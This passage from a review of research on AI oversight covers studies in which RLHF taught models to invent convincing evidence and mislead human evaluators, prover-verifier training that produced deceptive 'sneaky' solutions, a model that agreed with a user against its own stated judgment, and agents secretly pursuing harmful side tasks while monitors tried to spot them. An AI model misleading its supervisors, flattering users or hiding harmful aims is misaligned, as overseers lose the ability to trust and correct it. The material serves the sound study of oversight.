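| Confidence in wrong answers | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Average confidence | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Average Brier penalty | 0.33 | 0.042 |

Policy B's average confidence is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66, compared with 0.9 for policy A, so a developer who rewards confidence will get policy A. The Brier penalty is the squared gap between the reader's confidence and the outcome. It averages 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33 for policy A and 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.042 for policy B, so a developer who rewards a low penalty will get policy B.

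The developer has to know which answers are right to calculate the penalty, but needs only a reader to reward confidence. Policy B also requires the model to have some idea of which of its answers are wrong. The best a model with no idea could do is leave the reader 60 percent confident every time, for a penalty of 0.24, which is still lower than policy A's.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

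Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether rewarding a model for people's approval makes its mistakes harder to spot. In one task, a small Llama 2 model answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which option was right and could consult the passage. In the other task, a coding model wrote programs, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct. They could run each program on their own test cases.

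The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two chatbots' answers. For programming, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly write simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | People's error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
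|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, so the extra approval was almost entirely undeserved. Carelessness doesn't explain the students' extra approval, since they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540). The trained question-answering model invented evidence that people found more convincing, including statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing. The trained coding model wrote tangled programs that were hard to read, so the students had to rely on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them.

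In another experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being right. Accuracy improved, and the remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from what the reward measured rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

A later examination of the code weakens the evidence on question answering. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward models were never given the passages, so they could score an argument only by how it sounded. The model being trained was given only the start of each passage, which in about 86 to 88 percent of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. Training could therefore make the model's arguments more convincing but could hardly make its answers more accurate.

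Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward, but they gave both models the full passage, used the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little beyond guessing. They report that the original researchers defended the missing information as realistic, because human raters can't check everything either.

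That defense has some merit, since many raters do judge answers they can't check. Yet a reward model that sees none of the passage can check less than a person with three minutes to search it. Together, the experiments suggest that rewarding approval can teach a model to be right when the judge can check its answers, and to persuade when the judge can't. But nobody showed the rerun model's answers to people, so the 28 percent it still got wrong may have become more convincing too. The programming result has a different weakness, because the setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

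### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Rewarding only correct answers can make a model's solutions harder to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a GPT-4-family model this way on grade-school math. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge a solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

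The researchers' remedy was to train the model, which they call the prover, against a much weaker one, the verifier. In the main experiment, the verifier had used about a thousandth as much computing power in its initial training. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover learns two roles. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role it should write incorrect ones that do.

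In the next round, the verifier also trains on the solutions the prover has just written, including the ones that fooled it. It therefore has to look for errors, because sneaky solutions will soon include any superficial sign of quality it relies on. The prover is rewarded if its solution is convincing and fits its role, and penalized otherwise.

Over the rounds of training, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and more quickly, although the training had used no human reactions. By the end, the solutions were as easy to judge as before training, and many more of them were correct. They were still correct less often than those of the model rewarded only for correctness, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. People also became worse at spotting the errors in sneaky solutions, so the same method can produce very effective deceptive text.

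The researchers also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not the solution was right. The verifier still became harder to fool because it kept learning from known answers, but people did not judge the solutions more accurately in later rounds. This comparison and the one on sneaky solutions come from pilot studies with design flaws, so they are weaker evidence than the improvement with helpful solutions.

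The benefit to people depended on the verifier's size. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow, and when it was ten thousand times smaller, training became unstable. The method also doesn't make explanations faithful, and Kirchner and colleagues even suggest having one model solve the problem and another write up the solution.

### Training a model to say how sure it is

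Text that can't be checked on the spot can still tell the reader how likely it is to be true. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained Llama 2 to do this by rewarding accurate beliefs in the reader. The model wrote a paragraph on a topic, and a reader used it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The reward was:

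reward = log(probability the reader gave to the right answer)

Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, so it favors honest probabilities. With natural logarithms, the model's reward is −0.11 when a reader gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, and −2.30 when the reader gives it 0.1. The invented policies A and B would average −0.98 and −0.21, so this reward also favors B.

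The model first had to learn to express doubt. The researchers sampled many paragraphs on the same topic and had another model merge them into one, stating a confidence for each claim based on how often it appeared. If 90 percent of the paragraphs named one band and 5 percent another, the merged paragraph would express strong confidence in the first. After training on these merged paragraphs, the model learned from the reward. The researchers used small language models as readers for this stage because human readers would have been too slow and expensive.

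The result also held for human readers. Crowd workers who answered trivia questions using the trained model's paragraphs were much better calibrated than those who used paragraphs from a model trained only to be factual, and about as accurate. The trained model also expressed doubt in biographies, which were not part of its training. Its biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne gave 75 percent confidence that he had worked for teams such as Ferrari and McLaren, and gave Ireland and Scotland as possible birthplaces. Byrne is South African, so even a model that is well calibrated on average can omit the correct answer from the possibilities it gives.

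Model readers probably worked well here because reading "75 percent confidence" takes little judgment. The crowd workers were also told to ignore what they already knew. Their forecasts therefore show that the stated confidence was accurate, but not that ordinary readers would adopt it. In the experiment by Kovach and colleagues, the participants who learned an AI's accuracy hardly used that information.

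### Training on people's decisions

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test so far of whether people can be left out of the training. Participants read short Reddit posts and judged whether a person or GPT-5.4 had written them. They saw hints that began "Look for", such as one about informal language, but no verdict from the AI.

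The researchers first collected 21,263 judgments from 2,452 volunteers, who were right 51.3 percent of the time. They used the judgments to train a predictor that estimates how many people would say "AI" after reading a given post and its hints. Given two sets of hints for the same post, the predictor identified the more helpful set 64.1 percent of the time, with half credit for ties. The researchers then trained Qwen 3.6, an open model, to write hints, using as its reward the log of the predicted chance that a person would decide correctly.

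In a test with 1,277 people, accuracy was 50.2 percent with no hints, 51.2 percent with hints from the untrained model and 63.8 percent with hints from the trained one. With the trained model's hints, people correctly identified 66.7 percent of human-written posts, up from 55.0 percent without hints, and 60.8 percent of AI-written ones, up from 45.4 percent. A greater tendency to suspect AI can't explain both improvements.

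For comparison, Shu and colleagues repeated the procedure with Qwen 3.6 playing the human reader. People who saw the resulting hints were right only 55.2 percent of the time. With the original hints, Qwen had classified 76.4 percent of the posts correctly, far more than people had, probably because it could recognize AI writing without help. Its judgments were therefore little help in learning which hints people need. Kirchner and colleagues may have avoided this problem by using a verifier much weaker than the model it checked.

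Training on people's preferences did no better. The researchers collected 18,891 choices between two hints and rewarded the model for writing the kind people preferred. Overall accuracy with those hints was at most 55.2 percent, and on AI-written posts it was no higher than without hints.

It is less clear what the successful hints taught people. One AI-written post described its author as "pumped but pretty nervous too". A hint could call this a neatly balanced contrast, which sounds like AI, or informal emotional language, which sounds like a person. Both hints would describe the same words, and the reader cannot check which description matters. When GPT-5.4 classified the hints for AI-written posts, 81.4 percent of those from the successful training pointed toward AI, compared with less than 40 percent for every other method.

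Some or most of the gain may therefore have come from hints that gave away the model's opinion. The experiment had no control group that saw only Qwen's verdict, which would have shown how much of the gain came from these hints. The model may have learned to persuade readers, with the answer key directing that persuasion toward the truth. If the model misjudges a post, the same skill would push readers toward the wrong answer.

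In a second task, people judged whether a speech in the US Congress came from a Democrat or a Republican. Hints trained on human decisions raised their accuracy from 50.7 to 61.7 percent. This suggests that the method can work for tasks other than spotting AI writing, though it required another 11,615 human judgments.

### Training a model to be predictable

Developers can also reward explanations that help someone predict the model's answers. This requires only the model's own answers to changed questions, not the correct ones. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained reasoning traces this way, with another language model as the predictor. When a trace led to a wrong prediction, the model rewrote it, and the rewritten trace became a training example if it led to a correct prediction.

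The largest gains were on planted hints. On questions about whether one sentence implies another, the share of hint-driven answers that the predictor caught rose from 12 to 87 percent, while it wrongly attributed the answer to the hint in fewer than 3 percent of the other cases. In one test, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat the last donut, which her husband had been saving, and said she thought it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with her and treated the matter as minor in its trace. After training, it wrote in the trace that the act was inconsiderate, then added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." It still agreed with her in its answer, but a reader of the trace could now see why.

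This is closer to truth than to persuasion, though it is truth about the model, not about donuts. The training carried over to new hints in favor of an answer, but hardly to hints against one, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. On follow-up questions with no planted hint, prediction accuracy rose by only about 2 points.

Even that small gain did not always come from the traces. On two of four datasets, the predictor improved similarly when it saw only the model's answers, so the model had become easier to predict without explaining itself better. *Self-CTRL* (2026) reports the same effect from training a model's behavior to match its stated rules. The accuracy of predictors that never saw the rules rose from 73.0 to 78.5 percent because the model had moved toward generic good behavior that anyone would expect. A developer who looked at accuracy with the explanation instead of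 Normalized Simulatability Gain would credit the explanation for the improvement.

Hase and Potts used only models as readers in their tests, and the choice of model can change the result. In a study by Karvonen and colleagues, an AI investigator experimented with changed prompts and wrote explanations of models' unexpected behavior, and each model was then trained on the explanations of its own behavior. The trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific and often false claims about what would change the behavior. Testing the explanations only on a weak predictor would have made the training look successful.

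## Whether explanations help people supervise stronger AI systems

People who supervise a stronger AI system may know less about the task than it does. A participant in a maze experiment could have found the exit with enough time, but an engineer reviewing a much better programmer's code may never find the flaw in it without help.

The errors that matter most may be rare. Suppose an AI makes 100,000 changes to a company's software, and 100 of them are dangerous. An engineer reviews them, catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones, and wrongly flags 5 percent of the safe ones. Her *d′* is about 2.9, far higher than most readers of explanations have achieved. Yet she flags 5,085 changes, and only 90 of them are dangerous. If the company has time to investigate one in ten of the flagged changes, it will find about nine of the 100 dangerous ones.

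A supervisor's judgments may also become training data. If she wrongly approves an answer, she can teach the AI to give more answers like it, whereas a doctor who wrongly trusts an AI harms one patient. Taking the majority view of several supervisors removes mistakes they make independently but not mistakes they share. Experiments by Wen and colleagues suggest that a model trained on approval can learn to exploit those shared mistakes.

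### Sentences that an AI checker was unsure about

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, studied a realistic version of this job. People checked whether sentences from Gemini's replies to real users were accurate. An AI checker did the same task. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they showed about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence. They took the most common verdict as its answer and the share of valid runs that gave that verdict as its confidence.

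The checker was right on 87.7 percent of 1,918 sentences, while a majority vote of unaided people was right on 80.6 percent. On the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the people's vote was right on 71.3 percent and the checker on 60.5 percent. Letting people decide those 280 sentences and the checker decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

The researchers then tested which parts of the checker's output would help people with the uncertain sentences. One group worked unaided, and nine other groups each saw a different selection of those parts. The groups averaged 72 people. The table shows three of the groups. When people saw no verdict, they count as accepting the checker's answer if their own answer matched it. The 45 percent is this reference's estimate from the group's overall accuracy, and the last two columns are also this reference's calculations.

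| Shown with the sentence | Correct when the checker was right | Correct when the checker was wrong | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 0.85 | −0.14 |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 1.18 | −0.23 |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% | 0.95 | −0.60 |

People who saw only the search results and quotations were right 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 67.3 percent for unaided people. They did better than unaided people when the checker was right and no worse when it was wrong. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict made people much more willing to agree with it, but little better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. People who saw the reasoning and verdict as well were right 69.8 percent of the time, not significantly better than unaided people.

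One likely reason is that the checker can find good sources and still draw the wrong conclusion from them, while a reader who sees only the sources can reach a different one. The checker was wrong on 40 percent of these sentences, so its conclusions were the least reliable part of its output. The displays warned people in several places that the information could be misleading, but people who saw the reasoning and verdict still relied on them too much.

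The benefit of showing evidence is less certain than the harm of adding the verdict. The improvement over no help had a p-value of 0.023, but it was one of nine such comparisons, so it would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. The loss of accuracy when people saw evidence, reasoning and a wrong verdict (p < 0.001) would still be significant after that correction.

### Practice, pay and confident mistakes

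To test how well the combination could do, Jain and colleagues collected about six new ratings for each sentence from people given search results and evidence. The majority vote was right on 84.5 percent of the uncertain sentences. Combining these votes with the checker's answers to the other sentences raised overall accuracy to 91.3 percent, from 87.7 percent for the checker alone. This is one of the few cases in which people improved on a more accurate AI in a realistic task.

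Some of that gain probably came from practice, because the new round was open to everyone who had taken part before. In a later round with practised participants, those working unaided individually judged 74.1 percent of the uncertain sentences correctly, up from 67.3 percent. Combining their votes with the checker's answers gave 90.3 percent accuracy. Adding evidence gave 90.5 percent, so the evidence no longer helped measurably. The fullest display, which showed evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1 to 70.0 percent. A company that tested its display only on new staff could therefore end up using one that makes experienced staff less accurate.

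Better pay did not solve the problem either. A larger bonus did make people rely less on wrong answers in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. Jain and colleagues offered some people a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80 percent of their ratings were correct, but those who saw the reasoning and verdict still did much worse than unaided people when the checker was wrong. Checking a claim on the web takes far more work than following a line through a maze, and someone who makes the effort may still not find the answer.

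Dividing the work by confidence also means that people don't catch the AI checker's confident mistakes. By this reference's calculation, the checker made about 236 mistakes, and about 125 of them were on sentences that no person reviewed because its confidence was above the cutoff. Even if people had judged all 280 uncertain sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have been only 93.5 percent. The method also depends on the AI's confidence being informative, which a supervisor can't assume if the system is deceptive.

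### A wider range of tasks

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found much smaller gains when they combined people with GPT-5-mini. Their 1,886 questions came from nine collections and covered graduate-level science, facts that require a web search, long stories, and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. On the 952 questions used for the main test, the model was right 68.9 percent of the time, and a majority vote of people was right 49.9 percent of the time. The best method of using confidence to divide questions between them reached 69.3 percent, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions, and the model's confidence was a poor guide to which ones.

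The researchers tried two kinds of help on questions where the model was least sure. In one, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. In the other, called delegation, the model split a question into parts, people answered the parts it was unsure of, and the model combined the results into a final answer. The table shows accuracy on 122 of these questions.

| Help | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) |
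|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Model's top two answers, with explanations | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Delegation | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing the top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain may be due to chance. Xu and colleagues call this overreliance. The accuracy figures are weak evidence for that, since people did no worse with the model's wrong answers than without them, and the difference between the two gains is within its margin of error of roughly 14 points. People's behavior when the model was wrong is better evidence. They adopted its suggestion 61 percent of the time, and those who did were right less often (22.0 percent) than those who rejected it (28.9 percent).

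Delegation avoided this asymmetry only because it had no clear benefit in either case. Xu and colleagues suggest that it carries less risk of overreliance because people answered the parts without seeing the model's answers. However, they also describe an interface that showed each part with the model's proposed answer, so it is unclear what people saw. Delegation did seem to help on questions that break into separate lookups, such as finding a politician who took up a post in the year of two other events. Accuracy on those questions rose from 45 to 55 percent, but there were few of them.

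### Opposed advocates

Debate extends the two-sided explanation. Two AI systems argue for different answers and can attack each other's claims, and a person decides who is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their judges. The judge only has to recognize a flaw in an argument once the opponent has pointed it out, so the proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

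The first tests with people used arguments by human writers about long stories. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*) gave crowd workers 90 seconds with a story and two possible answers to a question about it. Quotations from the story made the workers more accurate, but adding an argument for each answer did not. In a follow-up, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*) added a round of counterarguments and allowed five minutes per judgment.

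Two later experiments hid the story from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), most debaters came from a university debating team. They could show the judge short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine. The comparison group questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design with AI debaters. At each turn, another model chose the most persuasive of 16 candidate arguments.

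More recent studies dropped the hidden story and chose judges who already held beliefs about the subject. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics to judge claims about the disease. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known science and technology. For example, someone who thought supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed might read a debate about whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for them.

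| Study | Debaters | Judges' access to the source | Without help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | People | Story for five minutes | 74.8% | Not tested | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Quotations only | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Quotations only | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Quotations only | 60% | 78% | 88% |
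| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Debaters' citations | 63.2% | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | No source text | 41.3% | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| Jain and colleagues | AI checker | Free to search the web | 67.3% | Not tested | 64.9% |

For Rahman and Carro and their colleagues, the accuracy without help is the debate group's accuracy before the debate. Their single-adviser groups began at 61.4 and 51.3 percent accuracy.

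### What the hidden text contributes

The largest gains came from experiments in which the debaters had read something the judge had not. A judge who can't see the story starts out close to guessing, so any genuine quotation is likely to help. Judges in the two-round experiment could look for the passage themselves, and did about equally well with and without the arguments. Together with the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues and the results of Jain and colleagues, this suggests that much of an argument's value lies in the evidence it reveals.

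The amount of evidence judges see can't be the whole explanation. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, single human advisers revealed more of the story than debaters did (5.8 percent, compared with 3.5 percent), but their judges still did worse. A dishonest adviser can choose quotations that support the wrong answer and leave out the one that refutes it, which an opponent in a debate has a reason to supply. In 52 percent of the mistakes judges made with a human adviser, the adviser was dishonest and the judge had failed to get the key evidence from them.

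How well debate works also depends on the debaters' skill. When GPT-4 did the arguing, judges did no better with two debaters than with one adviser. GPT-4 repeated quotations it had already given, rarely engaged with its opponent's points and was bad at lying. Judges with GPT-4 as their only adviser were right 87 percent of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74 percent when it defended the right one. Human advisers deceived their judges more often, in 40 percent of the cases where they argued for the wrong answer.

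Khan and colleagues found that, with a language model as judge, more persuasive AI debaters led to more accurate decisions, since persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer. But the same judge became less accurate when single advisers were more persuasive. If this also holds for human judges and harder subjects, debate would improve as AI systems become more capable, while ordinary one-sided explanations would become more dangerous.

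Jain and colleagues had the least success with debate. Their version showed the checker's best case for "accurate" next to its best case for "inaccurate", with no replies. People did about as well with this display as without help, whether the checker's own answer was right or wrong, so they may have ignored the arguments. The display contained twice as much text as any other, and nobody had trained the checker to argue for a side it didn't favor.

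### Judges with beliefs of their own

Debate helped people correct wrong beliefs in both recent studies, although the second result, from Carro and colleagues, is weaker than it looks. Accuracy in their debate group rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (p = 0.028). But there were only two possible answers, so people who dropped their first belief and guessed at random would also have risen, to 50 percent. The single-adviser group began at 51.3 percent, so guessing would not have raised its accuracy. It is fairer to compare the final scores, which were 57.6 percent with debate and 48.8 percent with a single adviser. The published percentages are consistent with 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the single-adviser group, too few to rule out chance as the reason for that gap.

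The COVID-19 study provides stronger evidence, with 448 sessions of each kind and similar starting points. In that study, when a single adviser argued for a false answer to judges who had begun with the true one, only 49.3 percent of those judges still gave the true answer at the end.

The judges' probability estimates were also more accurate after a debate, with an average Brier penalty of 0.231, compared with 0.335 after a session with one adviser. Always answering 50 percent would give a penalty of 0.25, so judges did worse than that after talking to a single adviser and only slightly better after a debate.

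All these comparisons assume an adviser that is wrong about half the time. Michael and colleagues chose this as a worst case, to represent a system that has learned to sound right to people who can't tell the difference. Most AI assistants are more accurate. In the COVID-19 study, by this reference's calculation from the published results, judges were right 84 percent of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37 percent when it did not. If *a* is the share of cases in which the adviser argues for the truth and these rates stay the same, one adviser is better than a debate when:

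0.84*a* + 0.37(1 − *a*) > 0.70

This holds if the adviser is right more than about 70 percent of the time. For the human debaters in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, a similar calculation puts the threshold at about 86 percent. A supervisor who knew that an AI was honest and usually right would therefore do better to ask for its answer and a plain explanation than to use debate. Debate helps protect a supervisor who doesn't know this from a dishonest or mistaken AI, but it loses some accuracy whenever the AI would have told the truth anyway.

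### When nobody knows the right answer

Researchers can calculate all these figures only because they know the right answers. Supervisors need help most on questions whose answers nobody knows, so researchers have to simulate that situation. They choose a question that experts can answer, give it to people who can't answer it unaided, and use the experts' answer to score the result. Jain and colleagues had three trained raters judge every sentence and took the majority view as correct. The experiments with hidden stories relied on readers who had unlimited time with the text to supply the correct answers.

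How well such results carry over depends on whether the supervisor lacks information or skill. Someone who hasn't read a story can usually understand the sentence that settles the question, but someone who can't follow a proof may not see the error even when an opponent points to the exact line. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a gap in information. They also mention that two skilled debaters might both make arguments too complicated for the judge, and that their debaters may not have discovered every dishonest strategy.

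Expert answers are also sometimes wrong. Michael and colleagues reviewed the debates that judges got wrong and attributed 13 percent of them to faulty questions or answers. They estimate that even a perfect judge would have agreed with the official answers only about 92.5 percent of the time. Errors in the answer key may therefore explain a noticeable part of the gap between the debate judges' 84 percent accuracy and a perfect score. Jain and colleagues expect good answer keys to become harder to collect as AI systems overtake the experts who write them, and suspect that some subjects, such as moral questions, may already lack one.

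Some measures can be used without knowing the correct answers. Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness by how often a debater won, which requires only a judge. On the stories, where they did know the answers, debaters that won more often also led to more accurate decisions. A developer could therefore train debaters to win on questions nobody can answer, and hope that accuracy rises there too. That hope is reasonable only where the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood, and researchers can confirm this only on questions with known answers. Training a single adviser to be persuasive would make decisions worse.

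Judges' confidence is another signal of whether they are right that doesn't require an answer key. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, 61.3 percent of judges who had read a debate on their question answered correctly, compared with 74.0 percent of those who were at least 75 percent sure. A company could act on confident judgments and send the others for further review, but at this accuracy about a quarter of the confident judgments would still be wrong. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges were also too confident when they were more than 90 percent sure.

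### Transcripts with a known hidden aim

Researchers can also introduce the fault themselves. Xu and colleagues included 306 transcripts from earlier tests, and in some of them the test's designers had given the AI a harmful aim. In one collection, a supposed tutor tried to get people to do something unsafe, such as click a suspicious link. In another, an assistant defended false answers to factual questions. In the third, SHADE-Arena, an AI agent carried out an ordinary office task while secretly attempting a harmful one. Participants read a transcript and said whether the AI's behavior was suspicious.

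| Transcripts | Labelled deceptive | People correct | GPT-5-mini correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor with a hidden agenda | 64% | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| Assistant defending false answers | 67% | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| Agent with a secret second task | 67% | 42.2% | 57.8% |

People matched the model on the tutor but did badly on the agent. Calling every agent transcript suspicious would have been right about 67 percent of the time, which is better than either the people or the model did. People and the model also tended to flag different problems. People spotted a tutor trying to get a researcher's email address, while the model flagged dangerous links. In the agent transcripts, people recognized familiar kinds of fraud, and the model flagged amounts that didn't match the instructions.

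In principle, a company could use this by sending each transcript to whichever of them is more likely to catch the problem. But the model's confidence did not help with choosing, because on these transcripts it was about as high when the model was wrong as when it was right. The method that worked for Jain and colleagues would therefore have failed here. Delegation did not help either. The model split a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, none of which addressed whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

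The labels may partly explain the agent results. Xu and colleagues labelled a transcript deceptive if the agent completed its harmful task, and innocent if it completed only the ordinary one. An agent that tried to do harm and failed would therefore be labelled innocent, and a participant who noticed the attempt would be marked wrong. Even when researchers plant an aim themselves, they have to read the transcript to know what the AI did.

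The researchers also removed the AI's private reasoning from the transcripts because it would have made deception too easy to detect. This suggests that reasoning traces can be very useful to supervisors, as long as models keep writing down what they intend. Supervisors would lose this help if models could solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

A company could plant known faults among the real work that its supervisors review and count how many they catch. If they caught 80 of 100, their true catch rate for faults of that kind would probably lie between 71 and 87 percent. The result would be weak evidence about how well they catch faults that nobody had thought to plant, which a more capable system is more likely to produce. The planted faults would also have to be rare, because a reviewer who sees one a month may miss faults that participants caught in the study by Xu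 and colleagues, where two-thirds of the transcripts were deceptive.
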